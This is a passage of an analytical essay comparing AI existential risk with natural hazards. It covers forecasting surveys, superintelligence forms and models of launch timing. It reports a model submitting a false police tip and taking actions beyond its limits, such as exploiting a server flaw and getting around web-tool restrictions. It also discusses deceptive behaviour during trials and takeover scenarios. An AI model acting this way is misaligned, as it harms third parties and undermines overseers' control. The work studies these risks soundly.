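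The shift to language models has since become less reassuring. In the podcast episode *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025), he described how reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success, had led language models to seek goals and even deceive people.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The table reflects one philosopher's judgment, and other informed people may disagree with it. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease and related subjects for a four-month tournament. Superforecasters are generalists with an excellent record in short-term forecasting contests.

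*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that participants first made forecasts alone, then joined an online group of participants of the same type, and later debated in mixed teams. The organisers gave prizes for persuasive written arguments. Nobody could check forecasts of distant events in time to pay participants for accuracy, so the organisers used "reciprocal scoring", which rewarded participants for predicting the other participants' answers.

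The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as the population falling below 5,000. The researcher Rose Hadshar and the institute published the superforecasters' medians alongside Ord's figures.

| Cause | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Ord's existential catastrophe, next 100 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 10% |
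| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% | 0.1% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 3.3% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Other non-human causes | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 0.01% |
| All causes | 9.05% | 1% | 16.7% |

The superforecasters ranked nuclear war first for catastrophe and AI first for extinction. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* suggests the rankings differ because an AI could deliberately hunt down survivors.

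In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, experts were more worried than superforecasters. The experts' median estimates for all causes together were 20% for catastrophe and 6% for extinction. AI specialists put the chance of a catastrophe from AI at 12%, about six times the superforecasters' figure, and the chance of extinction from AI at 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' figure. Experts and superforecasters were closest on nuclear war.

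The superforecasters differed greatly from Ord on the size of the risks but ranked them similarly. They rated extinction from AI about 90 times as likely, and extinction from nuclear war about 17 times as likely, as extinction from non-human causes other than disease. So human-caused risks rank above these natural ones even in a group that thought AI extinction unlikely, and they still do when AI is left out.

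The size of the gap between human-caused and natural risks depends on how pandemics are classified. The superforecasters' medians for nuclear war, AI and engineered pathogens add up to a 6.9% chance of catastrophe, about 140 times the figure for non-human causes other than disease. Counting natural pathogens as a natural risk lowers that multiple to below seven. For extinction, it lowers the multiple only from about 110 to 76, because the superforecasters thought a natural disease was very unlikely to kill almost everyone. These sums are rough, since medians don't strictly add up and the organisers asked about pathogens in a separate, later survey.

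Forecasters also disagree widely, which the medians don't show. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* pools both groups and converts their forecasts to yearly rates. Those rates imply a median chance of extinction by 2100 of about 1% for AI and 0.005% for non-human causes other than disease. The middle 90% of the AI forecasts range from 0.0001% to 37%. About one participant in twenty put the non-human risk at 1% or more, and 1% is roughly the median for AI.

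Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that four months of argument between superforecasters and experts changed few minds, despite the prizes. Part of the disagreement was about timing. In the survey afterwards, the median probability that 78 superforecasters gave for human extinction caused by AI by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% when they assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070. The median among experts who answered rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times as high, so the two groups also disagreed about what AGI would do.

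Both groups nonetheless gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers. The superforecasters put nuclear war first only when dividing $50 billion in a world with no existing spending on any of these risks. They may have thought that work on AI was underfunded compared with work on nuclear risk.

### Newer surveys and public estimates

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a late 2023 survey of a much broader group, 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. A different set of respondents considered only cases in which people fail to control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. Those cases are included in the first question, so they can't be more likely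 than the outcome it describes, and the wording or the choice of respondents must have affected the answers.

People who work on the problem give higher estimates. In February 2026, before a summit for leaders in existential risk and AI safety, 59 attendees estimated the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median estimate was 25% and the mean was 34%. These estimates are a useful record of what the field believes, but most people who think the risk is negligible would not have attended the summit.

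Individual researchers have also given estimates this year. Gold (2026) reports in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) puts the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. By contrast, the superforecasters' median estimate in 2022 for extinction from AI by 2030 was 0.0001%. Hubinger's estimate covers a few more years, but that can't explain a 100,000-fold difference.

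None of these newer sources included questions about asteroids or volcanoes, so they allow only an indirect comparison with natural risk. Even the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate for AI is more than three times the one-in-ten limit on natural extinction derived from humanity's survival, 0.115% per century.

### RAND's assessment for the US government

In 2022, Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which made the Department of Homeland Security responsible for having experts assess the dangers of global catastrophe and human extinction. Pielke (2024) explains in *Global Existential Risks* that the law defines an existential risk as the potential for an outcome that results in human extinction. This definition is narrower than Ord's because it leaves out a permanent tyranny or collapse.

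*Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, by the research organisation RAND, covers AI, asteroid and comet impacts, climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. It estimates the likelihood and severity of each only "where feasible". That is a good reason not to rank them by probability, because a single list would make the figures for supervolcanoes and AI look equally well founded.

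In a RAND report, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) instead compared how each risk was changing. They found that overall global catastrophic risk had grown in recent years and would probably keep growing over the next decade. They expected the risk from asteroids and supervolcanoes to stay the same or fall, and the other four risks to rise.

This supports part of Ord's view without relying on his numbers, because the hazards that people influence are the ones getting worse. But a rising risk can still be smaller than a steady one, so the trend alone doesn't show that any of the four is already a greater risk than supervolcanoes.

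### False precision and framing

The economist and journalist Tim Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, mocks the habit of answering complicated questions with made-up numbers. Gold objects that such numbers sound like expertise. Journalists who hear "10%" from a safety lead at an AI company will take it for a professional estimate, but nobody has seen an AI cause an extinction, and no field has a track record of predicting one.

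That is a good reason not to treat 1 in 10 as a measurement, but it applies equally to anyone who says the risk is negligible. Vague words would also hide disagreements that people can see when they give numbers. Karger, who ran the tournament, argues in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that policy debates are harder without a set of probabilities to refer to, because people can't say how much more or less worried they are than others.

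Ord's margin of error, a factor of three, looks too small. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* describes it as surprisingly precise for risks whose order of magnitude is in doubt. One commenter replied that the factor may simply describe rounding, since rounding a number to the nearest power of ten on a logarithmic scale changes it by at most a factor of the square root of ten, or about 3.2. That would explain the factor of three but leave the real uncertainty unstated. Ord's 3.3% estimate for engineered pathogens is 330 times the superforecasters' 0.01% for extinction from the same cause, although his figure also includes collapses without extinction.

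The form of a question may matter even more. When the institute surveyed the public about extinction, people who answered in odds ("1 in ...") gave estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An institute employee thought the effect would be weaker among tournament participants, because most of the experts already had firm views and superforecasters are used to probabilities, but nobody had tested this. If the effect extends to experts, it could change every estimate in these tables, though it would be less likely to change the ranking if people used the same form for all the hazards.

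### Who the experts are

About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Many in that movement consider existential risk a priority, so the experts were probably more worried than a typical specialist. They also dropped out more often, at a rate of 51% compared with 19% for superforecasters. A commenter on the institute's announcement suggested that the experts who volunteered to debate existential risk for months were unusually open to strange ideas.

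The superforecasters are not a neutral sample either, because they are a small group who often discuss forecasts with one another and can share blind spots.

Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for disease and nuclear war, which suggests that how participants were selected affects the size of the estimates more than their order. Some people seem to be more pessimistic about every risk, so including too many of them would raise all the estimates together. However, selecting too many people with a particular interest in AI could move AI up the ranking by raising only its estimates.

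### Whether the estimates are exaggerated

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in a series of essays, *Exaggerating the risks*, that the evidence on climate change, engineered pathogens and AI doesn't justify estimates as high as those Ord and others have published. He points out that these estimates often come with little supporting detail, and that closer study of a particular hazard tends to make extinction look harder to bring about.

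Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, also argues that high estimates usually weaken the case for reducing the risk. In the simplest version, each century has the same value and the same chance of catastrophe, *r*. The expected number of future centuries is then

(1 − *r*) / *r*

If the risk of existential catastrophe were the same every century, humanity would survive an average of five centuries at Ord's estimate of 1 in 6, and 99 at 1 in 100. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth would raise those averages to 5.1 and 99.1. The gain is a tenth of a century in both cases because the higher risk allows a larger reduction but leaves a shorter expected future to protect.

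Ord thinks humanity could survive only a handful of centuries at the present level of risk, and that it will either fail or greatly reduce the risk. If it reduces the risk, surviving this century is worth far more than in the simple model, which assumes a constant risk. This is an argument for the importance of reducing the risk, but it doesn't show that Ord's numbers are accurate.

Some defenders accept lower estimates. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng's view that the Stern Review's 0.1% a year was at least ten times too high. A tenth of that rate is about 1% per century, close to the superforecasters' total. A smaller risk can still be worth reducing. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) calculates that cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would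 save more than eight million lives on average, although he isn't sure how worried he should be.

*Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, a forum post from June 2026, describes how the optimiser's curse affects such rankings. The top-ranked hazard is likely to be one whose risk the estimator has overestimated. Suppose ten hazards all have a true risk of 1 in 1,000, and each estimate is typically wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the highest estimate will typically be about 35 times too high. If the typical error is a factor of three, it will be about five times too high.

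The curse matters more for human-caused risks because estimates of them are less certain. A 35-fold correction would reduce Ord's figure for AI to about 1 in 350, still nearly 30 times his total for natural risks. The factor of 50,000 in the post's title would reduce it to 1 in 500,000, well below the figure for supervolcanoes. The right correction depends on how large the errors are and how plausible each danger seemed before anyone made an estimate, and people disagree about both. Thorstad's detailed criticism is more useful here than a general discount because it can show which figures are too high.

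### What past forecasts can be scored on

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, note that feedback on existential risk forecasts is slow and that good substitutes for long-run outcomes are hard to find. One substitute is reciprocal scoring, which rates forecasters on how well they predict other people's answers. The fifth of superforecasters who did this best gave a median of 0.088% for human extinction caused by AI by 2100, under a quarter of the figure for all superforecasters. But superforecasters scored better than experts mainly because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, which may reflect familiarity with one another more than insight into AI.

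The other approach is to score the same people on events that have already happened. Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 now have answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Both groups underestimated AI progress. On average, superforecasters had given a probability of 9.7% to the progress that occurred on four AI benchmarks, and experts had given 24.6%. They had given probabilities of 2.3% and 8.6%, respectively, to an AI performing at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology. Hydrogen was more expensive than they expected, and much less carbon was captured.

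The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. Accuracy on these questions also had no clear relation to people's beliefs about risk by 2100, so the scores don't show whether the worried or the unworried forecasters were right.

The superforecasters' mistake about AI still matters for their 0.38% estimate, which allowed for the possibility that AGI would arrive late or not at all this century. Their conditional estimate of 1% is more relevant for anyone who now expects AGI well before 2070. But the same people made that estimate, and nothing has yet tested their belief that humanity would probably survive AGI.

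More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

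## How the form of a superintelligence changes the danger

A fast system, a large collective and a system of higher quality could cause a catastrophe in different ways, and each would weaken different safeguards, though surveys usually treat AI as one hazard. None of these systems exists yet, so most of the evidence consists of hypothetical scenarios.

A scenario can show that a path to catastrophe is coherent, but not how likely it is. One believable account of a program that pays people to do physical work is enough to refute the argument that software can't hurt anyone because it has no body. But adding detail makes a scenario less probable even as it becomes more vivid, since five steps with an 80% chance each have only a 33% chance of all happening. Rejecting one scenario also proves little about the overall risk, because there may be many others. Ten independent paths with a 5% chance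 each give a 40% chance that at least one leads to catastrophe. The paths are rarely independent, though. If all ten require a system with harmful goals, they become more or less likely together.

### Speed and the time to respond

To stop an automated system that starts doing something harmful, someone must notice, work out what is happening, decide what to do and have the means to do it. If that takes ten minutes, a mind running 10,000 times faster than a person has the equivalent of ten weeks to continue the harm and react to anything it learns about the response.

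Financial markets have already had an accident of this kind with much simpler software. On 6 May 2010, automated traders helped turn one large sale into a crash. In *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, US regulators reported that the price of a leading share-index future fell more than 5% in under five minutes. An automatic safeguard then paused trading in it for five seconds, and the price began to recover. Nobody could have analysed the crash in those few minutes, but the exchange had already set the rule for pausing trading.

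A superintelligence's speed weakens safeguards that rely on human judgement during an event. It doesn't weaken limits that people set in advance, such as not connecting a system to equipment it doesn't need. It also doesn't remove physical delays, because a fast mind whose plan requires a new factory still has to wait for builders to finish it.

Human checks greatly slow a fast system. At 10,000 times human speed, a system does an hour of human work in about a third of a second. If a person then spends one minute checking that work, the overall speedup falls to about 60-fold. Until something went wrong, a company that skipped the check would get far more done than a careful competitor.

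### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

A developer can also take a long time to notice the actions of a model working at ordinary speed. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended behaviour by Claude models: exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form, reaching restricted data and getting around limits on a web tool.

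On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a page about an unsolved murder, it used a Philadelphia police form to submit a tip that it might have information about the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic didn't discover this until 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 or 8 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it.

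The case is good evidence that a leading developer can fail to notice a model's action for ten weeks, but weak evidence about superintelligence. Haiku 4.5 is one of Anthropic's smaller models, and its speed didn't cause the delay, because nobody would have noticed a tip from a slower program any sooner. The model doesn't seem to have been hiding anything. Its instructions ruled out logging in, buying things and entering personal data, but not submitting forms. The tip mentioned someone "matching the description", although the page contained no description of a suspect. This fits Anthropic's view that the model was only producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal.

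The case therefore can't show how long people would take to detect a capable system that was trying to avoid notice. It also can't show how often such incidents happen, because a few disclosed cases don't reveal how many runs went as intended. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, told TechCrunch that the voluntary disclosure was encouraging but highlighted the need for independent verification.

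Once Anthropic knew about the behaviour, it was still able to respond by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The worst scenarios involve a system that could prevent its developer from responding, or could do lasting harm before the developer noticed. In 72 days, a single copy writing continuously at the speed of Claude Opus 5 could produce about 330 million tokens, more than 20 times as many as Anthropic's model used to find its 3-SAT algorithm.

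### Collectives with no off switch

Thousands of companies might use AI agents to order supplies, set prices and move money. Even if each agent did its job as its owner intended, their interactions could cause shortages that no single company could foresee. A company that switched off its own agents would lose business to competitors that kept theirs running. By the time governments agreed that the whole network had to stop, hospitals and food distributors might depend on it.

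Simple programs have already behaved in ways their designers didn't specify. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues let learning programs set prices in a simulated market. The programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to answer a rival's price cut with temporary cuts, although nobody had told them to collude and they couldn't send each other messages. A regulator who inspected one program alone would have found only a method for learning which prices earned the most.

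*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) sorts failures in groups of agents by the agents' incentives. Agents with the same aim can fail to coordinate, agents with different aims can come into conflict, and agents can cooperate when people would prefer them not to, as the pricing programs did. Testing each agent separately could miss all three kinds of failure.

Safeguards that examine or shut down one system at a time work less well against a collective superintelligence because it has many members. People can still monitor how the members communicate, which takes the members time and usually leaves records. A collective also needs a great many computers, which people can find and disconnect, though doing so may be very expensive or disruptive.

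Another obstacle for human conspiracies is that a member may talk. If each of 1,000 people independently has a 1% chance of exposing a plot, someone almost certainly will. A thousand copies of one model might all behave alike, so the chance of exposure could stay close to 1%. A collective of varied systems is safer in this respect, although its interactions may be harder to predict.

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) consider the possibility that AGI will first appear as a patchwork of less capable agents with complementary skills. They argue that developers should not only make each agent safe but also design and oversee the markets in which agents deal with one another. This would address the pricing problem better than inspecting agents one by one, but it works only if the agents stay within markets that somebody controls.

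### Drexler's bounded services

A collective might also be the safest form of superintelligence. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued for this view in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He objected to the usual picture of a single agent with long-term goals of its own. He argued that AI development mostly produces services, which are systems that perform a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, and then stop. Developing new services could itself be a service, so AI could accelerate AI research without any one system redesigning itself. Together, the services might exceed human ability at every task people wanted done, without any of them pursuing a plan for the world.

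Under this arrangement, people would decide which tasks to run, limit the time and resources for each, and use some services to evaluate the proposals of others. Drexler thought there would be little need to build a dangerous agent, though he didn't claim it would be impossible. He also thought that if one emerged, people would already have superintelligent services they could use for defence.

Much of the disagreement is about what customers will want. Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) argued that systems able to act for themselves would beat systems that only advise, because they are more useful and because acting helps them learn. An agent that books a trip, for example, saves more time than a service that lists flights. Developers have moved in Branwen's direction and now train models to act over many steps. But most agents still do limited jobs for a customer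 and then stop, so a weaker form of Drexler's picture could survive. It would fail if the most profitable job for an agent were running a whole company for years.

### Quality and plans that people cannot check

A system of higher quality might produce plans whose flaws nobody can see. At first, experts would examine every step. But the plans would work, and the checks would take time and find nothing, so the experts would gradually start to approve proposals because earlier ones had succeeded. Eventually they might approve one with a consequence they would have rejected had they known about it. This could happen without any hostile aim if the system's aim differed from the experts' in a way the earlier plans never revealed.

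Specialists studied the digital signature scheme HAWK and missed a serious weakness that Claude Mythos Preview later found. A system that can find flaws experts overlook could presumably also propose a design with flaws they would overlook, whether by accident or on purpose.

Quality superintelligence therefore weakens expert review more than any other safeguard. Checks that don't require understanding still work. For example, the proof checker Lean can verify that a proof establishes a stated theorem even if no person can follow the proof. But nobody knows how to state "this policy will be good for people" as a theorem. People could also refuse to carry out plans they don't understand, but they would then lose much of the benefit of having built the system.

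Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, don't think safeguards would hold against a mind far better than ours. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that everyone will die if anyone builds such a mind with "anything remotely like current techniques" (quoted by Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas website).

Developers train a modern AI until it behaves well, rather than writing its goals by hand. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the resulting drives may match the developers' wishes only in situations like those in training. They compare this with evolution, which gave people a taste for sweet, energy-rich food, after which people invented sweeteners with almost no energy. A superintelligence whose drives had diverged from its developers' wishes in a similar way would probably have uses for the Earth's resources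 that left no room for people, and a reason to stop people from interfering.

AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) says Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think loss of control is the one "easy call" anyone can make about superhuman AI. They don't claim to know how it would happen, just as someone playing against a top chess program can't predict its moves but can predict who will win. *Resources for Chapter 6*, on the book's website, calls trying to counter, contain or keep up with superintelligent AIs "a dicey affair".

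They add that developers would have only one chance. A developer can correct a weak system after it misbehaves, but the first system able to defeat humanity must already be safe, and tests on weaker systems can't fully establish that. Space probes present a similar problem, because engineers can test them on Earth but can't repair them after launch.

The chess comparison is less convincing than the argument about goals. Chess players start with equal pieces, and a weaker player can win if given a large enough advantage. People would start with the power stations, factories and armies, while the system would have to discover many facts about the world by slow experiment. The argument about goals has some support. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic concedes it can't, for now, rely only on training to make its models behave well. This concession doesn't show that training must fail in a superintelligence,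 or that a small error in its goals would be fatal, and the book's confident conclusion depends on both claims.

### Intelligence and power

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) argue that a machine more intelligent than people would not necessarily defeat humanity. They distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern people have much the same brains as their prehistoric ancestors but vastly more power, because they have better technology. In their view, safety depends on how much power people give AI systems, and people can limit that power however capable the systems become.

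Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to spread slowly. After researchers invent a method, companies have to turn it into products, customers have to adopt the products, and organisations have to change how they work. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because owners had to redesign their buildings and production lines. AI should spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. An organisation would try a system in unimportant jobs first, and one that took instructions absurdly literally would fail there long before anybody put it in charge of anything important.

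However, a superintelligence could behave well during the trial and badly afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor treat this deception as an engineering problem that developers can study and reduce like other faults. Yudkowsky and Soares think developers would fail to overcome it at the first serious test.

They also disagree about whether a system needs anyone to give it power. The Philadelphia case lends a little support to each side. The police never decided to adopt AI, yet a model sent them a tip through a public form, so slow adoption didn't protect them. But the tip went no further than the website's spam. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend this sort of resilience, in which society limits the damage from misbehaving systems without having to prevent all misbehaviour.

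The distinction between ability and effect fits the results from 2026, when models refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis but still couldn't do Epoch AI's work to the standard it expects of its staff. The distinction is most reassuring about speed, because a fast thinker still has to wait for factories, customers and laws. It is less reassuring about quality, because a much better mind might find a way to gain power that requires little new equipment and nobody's informed consent. Slow adoption is also no protection if competing companies decide to hurry.

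### An asteroid and a superintelligence as hazards

Either an asteroid or a superintelligence might kill everyone, but they differ in ways that matter for prevention.

| Question | Asteroid | Superintelligence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does it adapt to defences? | No | It might, if they obstruct its goals |
| Does anyone profit from creating it? | No | Yes, its developers and customers could |
| Can anyone measure its frequency? | Roughly, from craters and telescope surveys | No, because none has existed |
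| Can people prevent it at source? | No, but they may be able to deflect it | In principle, by not building it |

A defence against an asteroid has to work only once, and the asteroid can't change course in response. If three independent defences each fail one time in ten, all three will fail one time in a thousand. A superintelligence with harmful goals could keep trying. Suppose each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and each failure has a 5% chance of alerting people. If people can stop the system as soon as they are alerted, its chance of ever succeeding is about 2%. If it can make another 1,000 attempts before they respond, the chance rises to about 64%.

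These numbers are invented, but they show why the delay before a response can matter more than the strength of any one defence. A faster system would make more attempts during the delay. A collective could make many at once, though it might be detected sooner. Higher quality would make each attempt more likely to succeed, and a system that learned from its failures would do better than calculated here.

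Profit can discourage or encourage prevention. Nobody loses money when astronomers deflect an asteroid, whereas a company that stops developing AI gives up income and may lose its market to a rival. But companies also lose customers when their products hurt people. Narayanan and Kapoor point to self-driving cars, where Waymo built a good safety record and expanded, while Cruise shut down after a serious accident. This incentive works for visible, survivable harms but does little to prevent a catastrophe that happens only once, after years in which the product looked safe.

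It is difficult to decide how much prevention is worth when the frequency of a disaster can't be measured. A space agency can compare the cost of a telescope with the number of undiscovered asteroids and how often they hit. For superintelligence, a government has to choose between expert estimates that differ by factors of hundreds or more.

Superintelligence is easier to deal with than natural hazards such as asteroids in only one respect, which is that people can prevent it from arising by not building it. Every developer capable of building it would have to hold back, including those who expect to profit or doubt the danger. The difficulty of prevention also depends on the form. If a superintelligence required one enormous computing project, governments could look for that project. A collective superintelligence might not require one, because companies could assemble it by connecting systems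 already on sale, and a ban on training larger models would not prevent that.

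## How state and step risks bear on when to build superintelligence

Developers who can delay building superintelligence also have to decide how long to wait. Waiting gives researchers more time to make the system safe, but it leaves people exposed to every danger that a safe superintelligence might have removed. The best date therefore depends on how quickly those dangers add up.

Bostrom's 2014 book distinguishes state risks from step risks. A state risk accumulates for as long as humanity stays in a given condition. For example, a civilisation that can't deflect large asteroids runs a small risk every year, so two centuries in that condition are about twice as dangerous as one. Humanity runs a step risk, which Ord calls a transition risk, only once, when it passes from one condition to another. Creating the first superintelligence is a step risk because most of the danger comes around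 the time it arrives. A system with harmful goals may soon cause a catastrophe, while one with good goals could protect people from then on.

The distinction between state and step risks does not match the one between natural and human-caused risks. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, a 2022 course project, classes nuclear war as a state risk along with asteroid impacts, because its probability also builds up year by year. The first atomic bomb test, by contrast, was a step risk, because the fear that it would ignite the atmosphere ended with the test. A hazard's origin affects what evidence people have about it, but only its classification as a state or step risk shows whether delay makes it worse.

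Superintelligence could arrive through many small advances rather than in a single step, and a world of competing AI systems might stay dangerous for decades. That lasting danger would be a state risk. The models below treat the launch as one event to keep the mathematics simple.

### Binder's model of the launch date

In 2021 Binder published a very simple model of the choice, which Bostrom summarises in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). Suppose humanity faces a constant background extinction rate of δ a year. A launch at time *t* causes extinction with probability *r*(*t*), which falls as safety research advances, and a successful launch ends all other existential risk. The chance of surviving until the launch and then coming through it is

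P(*t*) = e^(−δ*t*) × (1 − *r*(*t*))

Each year of waiting shrinks the first factor by a proportion δ and increases the second. Waiting pays as long as the second factor grows by the larger proportion, so the best moment comes when the two are equal:

−*r*′(*t*) / (1 − *r*(*t*)) = δ

Here −*r*′ is the rate at which launch risk falls. If a launch has a 90% chance of success this year and would have a 91% chance next year, the proportional gain is 1.1%. This far exceeds a background rate of 0.1%, so waiting is worthwhile.

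If launch risk falls at a constant rate *k*, then −*r*′ equals *k* × *r*. Solving the equation gives the highest launch risk worth accepting:

*r* = δ / (*k* + δ)

With *k* at 10% a year and a background rate of 0.1% a year, this is 0.001/0.101, or about 1%. A launch risk that starts at 10% takes ln(0.1/0.0099)/0.1, or about 23 years, to fall to that level. The table repeats the calculation for other background rates, using Ord's estimates where his name appears.

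| Background danger | Rate per year | Acceptable launch risk | Wait, starting from 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asteroids and comets (Ord) | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10 million | 138 years |
| All natural hazards (Ord) | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 92 years |
| Nuclear war (Ord) | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 69 years |
| All natural hazards, at the one-in-ten survival limit | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 8,700 | 68 years |
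| Engineered pandemics (Ord), spread evenly over the century | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 300 | 34 years |
| An illustrative higher rate | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 23 years |

In this model, even all natural hazards together, including asteroids, don't justify rushing to build superintelligence. Waiting 92 years adds a natural risk of about 1 in 11,000, at Ord's rate, and removes nearly all of the 10% launch risk. The 2022 project reached the same conclusion from different assumptions. Its author guessed that launch risk would start at 50% and fall by one percentage point a year, while a year's delay would add only 0.0001 percentage points of natural risk.

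The project's author thought the best argument for haste was that a superintelligence could help people survive other step risks, such as the spread of tools for engineering pathogens. This argument depends on the order in which the technologies arrive. Suppose such tools will bring a one-off extinction risk of 1 in 30, which a safe superintelligence would eliminate if it came first. Launching the superintelligence first, at a risk of 10%, gives a 90% chance of survival. Launching it afterwards gives the same chance if the launch risk has fallen to 6.9%, which takes just under four years if the risk falls by 10% a year. If the delay is longer, launching afterwards is safer.

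The results also depend on how fast safety improves. If *k* is 1% instead of 10%, the wait at a background rate of 0.1% shortens from 23 years to about ten, because each year of delay improves safety less. At Ord's natural rate, the wait lengthens from 92 years to 691, because delay adds so little risk that even slow progress is worth waiting for.

If safety doesn't improve, the formula gives an acceptable launch risk of 100%. A constant background risk will eventually kill everyone, so any launch with some chance of success is better than none. But this reasoning leaves out the value of the time humanity would have without a launch, which would average a million years at Ord's estimated rate of natural extinction risk.

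In the model, different decision-makers could also want different launch dates. A government that believes it has a 1% chance of being destroyed each year would accept a launch risk of about 9%, even if the risk of human extinction were much smaller. Safety research that reduced launch risk from 20% to 8% might therefore lead that government to launch, even though humanity as a whole would do better to wait.

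### Bostrom's case for an earlier launch

Bostrom arrives at much shorter waits because he takes a person-affecting view, which in his paper means considering only the interests of people who already exist. For them, the main background danger is disease and old age, which kill about 170,000 people a day. He compares building superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease.

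In his simplest case, people have an average of 40 years left to live. A successful superintelligence would keep everyone's yearly chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which corresponds to a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If a launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, it increases average remaining life when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below 97%. The threshold depends heavily on how much life people would gain. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33%.

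Bostrom then lets launch risk fall over time, as in Binder's model. Individual mortality now takes the place of the extinction rate. If *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before launch and *m*₁ the rate after it, the highest acceptable launch risk is

*r* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*k* + *m*₀)

With *m*₀ at 1 in 40, *m*₁ at 1 in 1,400 and *k* at 10%, this is about 19%. A launch risk of 10% is already below that, so the best wait is zero, compared with 23 or 92 years when only extinction counts. The two models can differ this much even with the same estimates of the risks from asteroids and AI.

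| Yearly fall in launch risk | Starting at 5% | Starting at 20% | Starting at 50% | Starting at 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Very slow progress makes waiting pointless, and very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary, so the longest waits fall in between.

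The assumed death rate makes short waits look worse than they are. A constant rate of 1 in 40 implies about 200 million deaths a year. But 170,000 deaths a day is only 62 million a year, or roughly 0.8% of the world's population, because most people are too young to be likely to die soon. Putting 0.8% into the formula lowers the acceptable launch risk from 19% to between 6% and 7%. Someone facing a 10% launch risk should then wait about four years instead of launching at once. The correction matters less for long waits, because the death rate rises as today's population ages. It doesn't affect the 97% threshold, which depends on life expectancy.

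### What the fuller models change

People often care less about benefits in the distant future. If they discount future benefits by 3% a year, centuries of extra life lose most of their value, and the highest launch risk worth accepting falls from 97% to about 44%. Someone facing a 50% launch risk that won't fall would then never launch. If life after a successful launch is twice as good as life now, the threshold rises to about 72%, still with the 3% discount.

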